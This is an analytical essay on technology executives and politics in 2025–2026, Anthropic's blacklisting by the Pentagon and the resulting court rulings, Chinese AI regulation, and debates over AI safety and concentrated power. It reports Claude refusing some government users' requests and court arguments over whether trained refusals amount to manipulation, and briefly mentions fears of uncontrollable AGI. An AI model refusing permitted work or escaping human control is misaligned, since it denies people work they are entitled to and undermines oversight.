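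Several executives changed their tone within days. Passantino (2026), in *Big Tech's Left Turn*, reports that Musk deleted a post urging people to vote Republican and later said he was "not MAGA". Jeff Bezos of Amazon, who had contributed to Trump's White House ballroom, pointed out that he had worked with every president since Bill Clinton. In late October, when a Democratic victory looked likely, Meta had announced the departure of Joel Kaplan, the Republican who managed its relations with Trump.

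Karp went furthest, using the word "progressive" eight times in an interview with *Politico*, where he called Palantir's products "essentially progressive" and said he had been a Democrat all his life. Earlier that year he had told CNBC that AI would reduce the power of highly educated, often female voters who mostly supported Democrats. His Democratic past was real, and even Toscano, a hostile critic, notes that he and Palantir had contributed to Democrats including Kamala Harris.

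Democrats had reason to doubt these conversions. On 13 November, Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons told Musk to preserve documents about Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which had restricted coverage in Ukraine during Russian air attacks. Their party would be able to issue subpoenas from January.

The executives had never spoken for all their staff. In 2024, employees of Google, Microsoft and Amazon who gave to presidential campaigns gave mostly to Harris. After the midterms, workers at OpenAI, Meta and other firms noticed that their leaders were saying very little, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Says Tech Leaders Misread Politics by Backing Trump* (2026). Not all of the unease was ideological, since some worried about laws against data centres. But skilled workers who dislike their company's politics can leave for a competitor, which gave these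 employees more bargaining power than Gastev's staff had in Moscow.

### Belief, profit or fear

The journalist Gil Durán attributes the technology leaders' conduct to their beliefs. In *The Nerd Reich* (2026), he describes a "cult of apocalyptic billionaires" who want to use cryptocurrency and AI as weapons to end democracy and countries such as the United States. He told a New York audience that he lets the billionaires tell much of the story in their own words (Hendrix, 2026, *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'*).

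This fits a few people well, such as Balaji Srinivasan, who wants to build new states outside existing democracies. It fits Altman, Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta much less well, as none of them has published a plan to abolish the United States, and a nationalist president would be an odd ally for anyone with such a plan. Musk's motives are harder to judge. He gave enormous sums before he knew who would win, and supported Trump again after Trump had threatened his business. Conviction could explain that, but so could his rocket company's dependence on government contracts.

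The quick changes of November 2026 count against shared ideology, though not decisively, because a believer might also keep quiet after losing an election.

Commercial interest explains more of the companies' conduct. They wanted contracts, lighter regulation and electricity for data centres, and Trump could help with all three. They had also courted earlier governments. Michael Scherer, quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats’ Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech* (2026), recalls that Barack Obama went to Google's headquarters in 2007 to present his campaign's technology policy. Leading the Future's two branches also fit this explanation, because they fund candidates from both parties, which an enemy of democracy would seem to have little reason to do.

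Commercial interest less easily explains why the executives tied themselves so closely to one unpopular president. Five weeks before the midterms, Altman, Zuckerberg and others went to the White House to support Trump's "Super Intelligence" agenda. According to Newsroom America's summary, MIT Technology Review calls this a plain miscalculation, because data centres and other large projects take longer to build than a president stays in office. The executives may have overvalued their access or been afraid to refuse.

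Technology leaders had reason to fear Trump. In a 2024 book, he wrote that Zuckerberg would spend the rest of his life in prison if he interfered in that year's election. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme, and when a reporter asked Trump whether his threats had led to this, he said "Probably". Meta also paid $25 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought against it. According to Techdirt, a federal judge found in August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of AI.

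Fear of retaliation cannot explain why Musk and Andreessen supported Trump before he had any power to punish them, but it better explains the gifts and concessions that came after he won. The Democrats' planned inquiries also frightened executives, but a lawful investigation is different from punishing a company for what its leaders say.

Profit and fear are often hard to separate as motives. In August 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licences. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump at the White House a few days earlier. Trump later said that he had asked for 20 per cent and that Huang had bargained him down to 15. Nvidia wanted the sales for commercial reasons, but it needed the government's permission to make them, which gave it a strong reason to avoid a quarrel.

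Trump's early donors probably acted from conviction and interest together, and most of the others from interest reinforced by fear.

### The dispute over "technofascism"

Critics who call these relationships "technofascism" mean different things by it. The philosopher Alberto Toscano asks whether a new form of capitalist power is emerging around the largest technology companies. He thinks critics pay too much attention to what billionaires say and should look at the systems that companies such as Palantir build for tracking, detaining and killing people. He quotes the technology scholar Jathan Sadowski, who says that Palantir has provided "the data infrastructure for fascism" since the company was founded.

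Toscano's approach has the advantage that Karp's sudden progressivism does not affect it, because a database works the same way however its maker describes his politics. But Toscano also acknowledges that governments of both parties built many of these tools. Palantir was founded in 2003 and has worked for every president since. If the same software served Obama and Biden, the software alone cannot make a government fascist, and the argument must rest on what Trump's officials did with it. Toscano accepts much of this when he says that the change is in how the parts fit together.

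The writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor put more weight on ideas. In an essay for *The Guardian* in April 2025, they described an "end times fascism" shared by religious nationalists and rich technologists who expect a catastrophe and plan to survive it in bunkers, private cities or on Mars. They contrast this with the 1930s, when fascists promised their followers a golden age after the violence. Their account of the bunkers is perceptive, but it fits Andreessen poorly because he expects abundance.

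Some historians reject the fascist label for Trump himself, which would also rule it out for his business supporters. Richard Evans argued in January 2021 that fascists wanted to conquer other countries and regiment their own, whereas Trump encouraged Americans to resist regulation. The point about regulation applies even more clearly to investors who wanted fewer rules for AI. However, Evans was writing before Trump's second term. Robert Paxton, who had long resisted calling Trump a fascist, dropped his objection after the attack on the Capitol, also in January 2021.

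A government can be authoritarian without being fascist, and it can break the law without being authoritarian. Several federal judges have found that Trump's administration broke the law. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman also rejected its claim that civil service law takes away powers that belong to the president, and warned that accepting it would upset the constitutional balance, as Wagner reports in *Judge* (2026). Such rulings would have been very unlikely under an established dictatorship, which would not have let the opposition win Congress either.

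The executives' behaviour is further evidence of the difference. Eight days after the election, with two years left in Trump's term, Karp could say in public that he belonged to the other party, whereas Soviet engineers who changed their public opinions after the Shakhty trial could only move towards the government.

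## Developers under state pressure: Anthropic and Chinese AI companies

Alex Karp changed his political language in November 2026 with no obvious penalty. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had refused a single contract term that February, and the Defense Department responded by shutting it out of military work. In China, developers need government approval before they can offer a chatbot to the public. Both governments can put heavy pressure on developers, but developers in the two countries have very different means of resisting.

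### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its usual rules for them to allow work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which software would pick a target and fire without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

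In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. An agency may lawfully buy location data on millions of people, for example, but until recently it lacked the staff to trace each person's movements. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them.

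In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its AI contracts. In the memorandum, he promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until five o'clock on the 27th to agree. If it did not, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

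Anthropic refused on 26 February. At 3.47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. The government had previously used such labels for companies from rival countries, such as China's Huawei. Specialists quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026) said the government had never imposed this penalty on an American company.

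### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but published contract language under which its system would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy required human control. After criticism, it added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans. Musk's xAI had already accepted the department's standard for classified work, and The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to "any lawful" government use.

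In an internal message that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". The weapons clause looks weak, because the department writes the policy it refers to and could change it. OpenAI said in its defence that it would also run the models on its own cloud systems, with its own safeguards and security-cleared staff. That could protect against misuse better than a promise in a contract, if the staff can see enough to notice misuse and the company is willing to stop it.

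### Who should set military limits

Like Karp, the government has a good argument based on democracy. Hegseth wrote that the president and the people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". His under secretary, Emil Michael, also told the California court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. An officer facing an attack cannot reasonably wait for a company's approval.

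Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. This is mainly an argument for choosing another supplier. Elected control of the army does not require the government to punish a company that won't sell it something. Amodei agreed that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to a competitor.

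Anthropic's position also has a weakness, because its limits protected Americans only while the Pentagon needed Claude and did not apply to competitors' models. Congress, whose members are also elected, could set rules for every supplier.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked one on 26 March 2026, seventeen days after Anthropic sued, and ruled for the company on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

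| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law, Section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct is a risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Was notice after the decision enough? | No | Yes |
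| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Lin found that the whole case against Anthropic rested on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that the company might disable Claude during a war. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Michael had also written that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, which Lin treated as direct evidence of retaliation. On 4 March, two days after signing the memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

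Lin said the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, focused on Claude's behavior. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and it had sometimes refused requests from government users, including the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic could not alter a model the military already had, but the department would eventually need a new one, with whatever new restrictions Anthropic had trained into it. The majority read "manipulate" broadly enough to cover training restrictions into Claude, which Anthropic did openly, and ruled that the law did not require a bad motive.

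The judges also mentioned a dispute over a recent operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in the operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The department said the question made it doubt that Claude would keep working. Amodei had already told officials that he did not object to that use.

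Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her opinion, she wrote that because "manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, it should mean something similarly deceptive. The trade group CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in court, develops the objection in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It argues that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk simply by being able and willing to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable.

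The judges could reach opposite results partly because they applied different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Their findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Katsas thought the government had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because the company campaigned for AI regulation. But Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the department gave the company a top-secret clearance, and Michael complained about the press in his memorandum. Lin has the better evidence on motive, although Anthropic's refusal is hard to separate from its public explanation of it.

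On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

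### Money from the Gulf

Anthropic has been more flexible about taking investment from authoritarian governments. In July 2025 *WIRED* published a message from Amodei telling staff that the company would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, where voters cannot remove the ruler. He expected the investment to enrich dictators and said he was unhappy about that. But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up with its rivals without some of it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

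Amodei distinguished between taking money from the Gulf and building large data centres there. He opposed the data centres because a government could seize or exploit the computers, whereas a shareholder with no vote and no board seat has little control. He also admitted that investors could gain "soft power" if the company came to count on their money in future funding rounds. He proposed seeing how much Anthropic could raise without making concessions, and refusing if the investors asked for any.

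Critics accused Amodei of hypocrisy, since he had publicly argued that democracies should keep their lead in AI. He himself raised the more practical objection that a company can refuse an investor's request most easily when it has other sources of money. Anthropic was looking to the Gulf because it thought its other sources were not enough. He also blamed competition, saying that the industry had failed to agree on restraint and that one company could not hold out alone, an argument any of his competitors could also make.

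The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, helped lead a $30 billion round in February 2026. MGX had already invested in OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI went further than Anthropic by agreeing to help develop a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi, with the US government's support. Defenders of the project argue that the Emirates would otherwise turn to Chinese suppliers.

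Selling shares to a dictator's fund is not by itself an alliance. The fund expects a profit, and Anthropic is not known to have given either government political support in return. The sale would become an alliance if Anthropic, for example, softened its views on exporting chips to the Gulf to keep an investor happy. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this, because the company could stop mentioning the subject.

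### Legal duties in China

Chinese law regulates the output of AI products much more directly. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China must uphold "core socialist values". Their systems must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the country's image. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. Providers of services that can influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt research and products that companies don't offer to the Chinese public.

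A technical standard issued in 2024 turned these duties into a test. A developer prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk and draws at least 1,000 of them, and its model must answer 90 per cent of those acceptably. The developer also keeps one list of questions the model should refuse and another of questions it should answer. If testers draw 300 from each list, the model must refuse at least 285 of the first and no more than 15 of the second. The second list includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer has to teach its model acceptable answers rather than make it refuse every political question.

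Some of these rules resemble those in other countries. The standard also covers discrimination, privacy and commercial secrets, and many governments do not want chatbots to help criminals. The important difference is that Chinese regulators protect the ruling party from criticism, and no election can replace that party.

Developers also have duties to the security services under Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum thinks foreign critics overstate the importance of the wording, partly because a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse the security services even without the law. If he is right, lawyers can learn little about the actual pressure on a company by studying the statute.

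### The party in the company and the fall of Jack Ma

The Communist Party's constitution requires a party branch in any company with at least three party members, which includes every large Chinese AI developer. Many branches mostly organise study sessions and social events, and some executives find them useful for dealing with officials. State bodies have also bought "golden shares", stakes of about 1 per cent that carry special rights. In 2021 a state body took 1 per cent of a major Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors.

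Jack Ma, who co-founded the online retailer Alibaba, had a private fortune, but it gave him little protection from the Chinese government. In October 2020 he told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. Within days, officials summoned him and stopped the share sale of his finance company, Ant Group, which would have raised more than $34 billion. Ma then disappeared from public view for nearly three months. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position, and in 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant.

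The regulators had some sound reasons for acting. Ant arranged a great many consumer loans but kept only about 2 per cent of them on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers defaulted. A cautious regulator in a democracy might also have wanted stricter rules. But because the regulators acted just after the speech, other founders learned that public criticism was dangerous, whatever the merits of the regulations.

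The government later tried to win back entrepreneurs. In February 2025 Ma sat in the front row at a meeting with China's leader, Xi Jinping. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, also attended. Economic growth had slowed, and DeepSeek had just shown that a Chinese company could come close to the best American models. As with the Soviet engineers after 1931, the state treated experts better once it needed them more, although Ma had lost control of a company, while some of the engineers had lost their liberty or their lives.

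### Leaving China

The authorities also worry about losing people with valuable knowledge. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. They apparently feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that American police might detain them as bargaining chips. *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. American export controls and investment rules also restrict these companies, so some of the caution may have been a response to American policy.

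Manus, a start-up whose AI agent attracted worldwide attention in 2025, tried to leave China. Its Chinese founders moved the headquarters to Singapore, and in December Meta agreed to buy the company for about $2 billion. The Chinese government began reviewing the sale in January 2026. In March the *Financial Times* reported that officials had stopped two of the founders from leaving China, and in April the government ordered the parties to undo the sale, even though the company was registered in Singapore.

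### Agreement or compliance

It is hard to know how many Chinese developers share the government's aims, because disagreeing in public is risky and agreeing is good for business. In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and Western models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer roughly a third, whereas leading American models refused very few. This is good evidence that Chinese developers comply with censorship, but not that they support it, since they would have to comply either way.

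Developers probably agree with the state more about technology than about censorship. Liang said in a 2024 interview that China could not always follow others and should contribute original research. That ambition suits Xi's policy, but it is also normal for a scientist. The government's "AI Plus" plan of 2025 calls for putting AI into most parts of the economy, and companies that sell AI have commercial reason enough to support it. The Manus founders' attempt to sell to an American company suggests that at least some entrepreneurs put customers and investors ahead of national policy.

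Military work is harder to interpret. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's armed forces and intelligence services. But soldiers can use DeepSeek's openly available models without the company's help, so military use alone does not show what DeepSeek's managers want. Nobody outside China has seen evidence of a Chinese developer publicly limiting military use and defending those limits against the government, as Anthropic did.

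### Courts, press, customers and exit

Courts partly protected Anthropic. Lin suspended a presidential order in less than three weeks. In Washington, fifteen outside briefs supported the company, including one from 149 former judges, and only one supported the government. But the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force. American courts have also protected a Chinese company, the phone maker Xiaomi, which won an injunction against a Pentagon blacklist in 2021. In China, companies can sue government agencies and sometimes win, but the party controls the courts, and a challenge to a policy backed by its leaders has little chance. Alibaba publicly accepted its 2021 fine "with sincerity".

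Amodei was able to explain his refusal in the American press before the government punished him for it. The appeals ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. In China, censors can stop the press from taking a company's side, and Ma's experience gives executives good reason not to seek its support.

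Private customers can keep a company in business after a government drops it, but they can also add to the pressure by pulling back. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the risks of dealing with it, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing billions in revenue. The Justice Department later conceded that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the military, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A Chinese developer may have just as many private customers, but regulators can close its whole domestic market. In 2021 they removed the ride-hailing company Didi's apps from Chinese app stores days after it sold shares in New York.

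The clearest contrast between Anthropic and the Chinese companies is in their freedom to leave. Anthropic could refuse the contract and keep selling to other customers, and its staff could resign and join a competitor. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which he did not carry out, shows that this freedom has limits in the United States too. The founders of Manus had moved their company to another country and agreed to sell it, but they still needed Beijing's permission to leave.

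## AI safety, emergency powers and concentrated control

Dario Amodei resisted the Pentagon partly because he feared what a government could do to its own citizens with AI. But he also wants a coalition of democracies to gain a decisive lead over its rivals, and others who fear an AI catastrophe want inspectors in data centres around the world. Critics who see something authoritarian in such plans often make three claims at once: that the ideas behind AI safety favour authoritarian rule, that a government could misuse those ideas to gain power, and that AI itself makes authoritarian rule easier. The third claim could be true even if everyone at the AI companies were committed to democracy.

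### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the glass and metal, and people would eventually have blown up cities.

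Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing terrible crimes, states cannot reliably solve global problems when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom counts as devastation the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

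A black ball technology could cause catastrophe in several ways. Nuclear bombs that were easy to make would give individuals the power to cause mass destruction. A weapon that gave a large advantage to whoever struck first would tempt governments to use it. If global warming were much worse, many people could cause a catastrophe by each doing a little damage, even if none of them meant harm. Scientists could also destroy the world by accident. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues did calculations and concluded that it would not.

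As a general defence, Bostrom favours slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He considers stopping all technological development unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself. He also doesn't expect much from improving people's motives. Suppose it might take anywhere from one to 100,000 destructive people to ruin civilisation with some future weapon, and each tenfold step in that range is equally likely. Halving the number of destructive people covers less than a third of one of these five steps, so it would prevent disaster in only about 6 per cent of cases.

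Bostrom's remaining options are much better policing and much stronger global governance. He illustrates the policing with a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record constantly. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can watch them. The software blurs intimate body parts, and people and machines watch the officers for abuses. Bostrom estimates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1 per cent of world output.

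Bostrom has serious reservations about mass surveillance and world government. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people bland and cautious. A world government might adopt a harmful ideology, leaving no other state to show that things could be done differently. Bostrom does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these risks. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay about his paper, complains that critics often misread him and points out that he calls mass surveillance necessary only for certain threats, such as a pathogen with which one person could kill billions.

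Bostrom's argument in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" has an authoritarian side. He calls for a capacity to stop people from causing a catastrophe but says little about who should control it. He writes that the hypothesis is compatible with one superpower imposing safety on everybody else, and not necessarily by "fully legitimate means". In a scenario involving a dangerous pathogen, he compares a state that refuses to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects their privacy to a failed state that harbours pirates.

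A dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning, so Bostrom considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests designing the system so that several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use it. Emergency powers normally end with the emergency, but these powers could not, because another dangerous discovery might come at any time.

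The system might also flag innocent people. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could. At one in a million, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide. Software that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag eight million, or a thousand for every real threat. Officers could clear most of them after a brief check, but might not if they had just seen a city destroyed. Bostrom expects that the public would then support locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter.

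The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Someone who agrees with Bostrom about the danger can still favor much milder measures than freedom tags. Bostrom recommends starting with measures such as background checks in certain laboratories and a few closely watched suppliers of synthetic DNA, which a parliament could pass as ordinary laws and later repeal.

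### The TESCREAL charge

Bostrom is also associated with longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. This view can make tiny changes in risk look enormously important. If ten million billion people could live in the future, reducing the chance of human extinction by one in a hundred million would save, on average, a hundred million lives. A planner who considered only that figure might sacrifice a great many living people to achieve the reduction.

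Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, asks what such a planner would rule out. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, including longtermism. Among the other six, transhumanists want to enhance human bodies and minds, while extropians and modern cosmists want to spread new kinds of minds through space. Singularitarians expect a superhuman machine intelligence. Rationalists, a community founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, try to reason and decide better, and effective altruists use evidence to find the best ways of doing good.

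Gebru and Torres (2024) argue that these ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could perform almost any intellectual task. According to Jaiswal's summary of their work, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres trace all seven to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed. They also point to overlapping membership, a shared belief in a coming paradise or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and tens of billions of dollars from wealthy supporters.

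Gebru and Torres's most practical argument is that building an all-purpose machine is inherently unsafe because nobody can properly test it. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry, but nobody can list everything that an all-purpose machine should and should not do. Gebru and Torres also say that talk of human extinction lets companies present themselves as safety organisations while they harm people and centralise power. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, repeats the charge about centralising power.

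In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply for Asterisk, Brennan objects that the label groups people who disagree about nearly everything that matters. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects the result to kill everyone, whereas Marc Andreessen considers any delay deadly. Brennan grants that the two share some unusual premises, such as the belief that minds descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. American Republicans and Democrats also share premises, such as the belief that citizens should choose their leaders, but treating them as one party would do little to explain an election.

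AI boosters and doomers plainly disagree about what governments should do now. Andreessen wants the state to leave AI companies alone, while Yudkowsky wants it to stop them. Torres argues in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the two camps have common origins, and elsewhere calls the futures that effective accelerationists and effective altruists want "more or less identical". That may be roughly true of the distant future they imagine in space, but their views on government matter more to the question of authoritarian rule.

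Other critics focus on the argument from ancestry. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Against TESCREALISM*, points out that anyone can discredit a belief by inventing a set that groups it with several bad ones. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, guests on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), wrote an essay that treats the attack on TESCREAL as a conspiracy theory. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition* calls it farcical to equate transhumanism with eugenics, but concedes that some proposed paths to safety could worsen inequality.

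An idea's ancestry is weak evidence about the people who hold it today. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and using correlation doesn't make anyone a suspected eugenicist. Gebru and Torres also quote discriminatory statements by present-day figures and document support for Charles Murray, who has written about race and intelligence. This is relevant evidence about those people, and perhaps about whom they would listen to if they gained power, but it does not show that they want a dictatorship. The list of influential believers includes Vitalik Buterin, whose main worry about AI is concentrated power.

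Brennan also answers the argument about sacrificing people for an immense future. Longtermist philosophers generally treat such conclusions as paradoxes to solve, with good reason, since a person who thinks an atrocity would prevent extinction is much more likely to be wrong than right. In the example above, a planner would need to know a policy's effect to within one in a hundred million, which no government can do. Many longtermists also count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so they should be unusually afraid of a dictatorship that nobody could end.

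Fear of a near catastrophe could lead someone to demand emergency powers even if they didn't care about the distant future. Someone who believes that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone soon expects, on average, 800 million deaths among people already alive. If ideas about AI risk ever help to justify authoritarian measures, they seem more likely to be forecasts for the next few years than theories about the distant future.

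### A lead for the democracies

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente" strategy. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, perhaps only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, building quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use this lead to achieve military superiority. It would also share the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy, until the remaining dictatorships found it better to stop competing.

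The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security. His main objection is that nobody knows how to control AGI, so the coalition could win the race to build it and then be unable to control it.

Even if the coalition could control its AI, a group strong enough to overrule every dictatorship could also overrule any democracy outside it. One government and two or three companies might in practice hold the coalition's lead. Voters in Brazil or Kenya could not remove that government's leaders. Its own voters could, but the advantage would pass to whoever they elected next, including a president who did not want to leave office.

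In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay published in January 2026, Amodei doubts whether existing institutions are mature enough for the power AI will bring. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thinks the essay's remedies are more worth reading than its warnings. Amodei's main political remedy is that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

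The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists four tools that worry Dario Amodei: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI advisers on strategy. Amodei would ban democracies from using mass surveillance or propaganda against their own people. He is more cautious about ruling out the other two because they have legitimate uses in defence. He worries that a few people could operate autonomous weapons, leaving too few "fingers on the button". He also includes AI companies among the possible sources of danger.

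Amodei's rule limits how the coalition uses its power but not how much it has. The same model that finds an enemy's submarines can probably search a citizen's messages, so the limit depends on people willing and able to enforce it. Anthropic's contractual limits, for example, never bound its competitors. The Decoder mentions critics who find Amodei's warnings hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir.

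Amodei wants elected governments to stay ahead in AI because he fears what dictators would do with it. This is far from an argument for authoritarian rule. The stronger criticism of his proposal is that somebody could misuse the lead he had helped to create.

### Enforcing a pause

People who distrust every possible winner of the AI race often want to stop it. A pause would need enforcement, since one country or company that carried on in secret could gain a huge advantage. Yudkowsky supports a treaty that would permit military strikes against countries developing forbidden AI, even if those countries had nuclear weapons. Torres criticises him for this but also favours a moratorium. Brennan cannot see how anyone would enforce that without the threat of military intervention.

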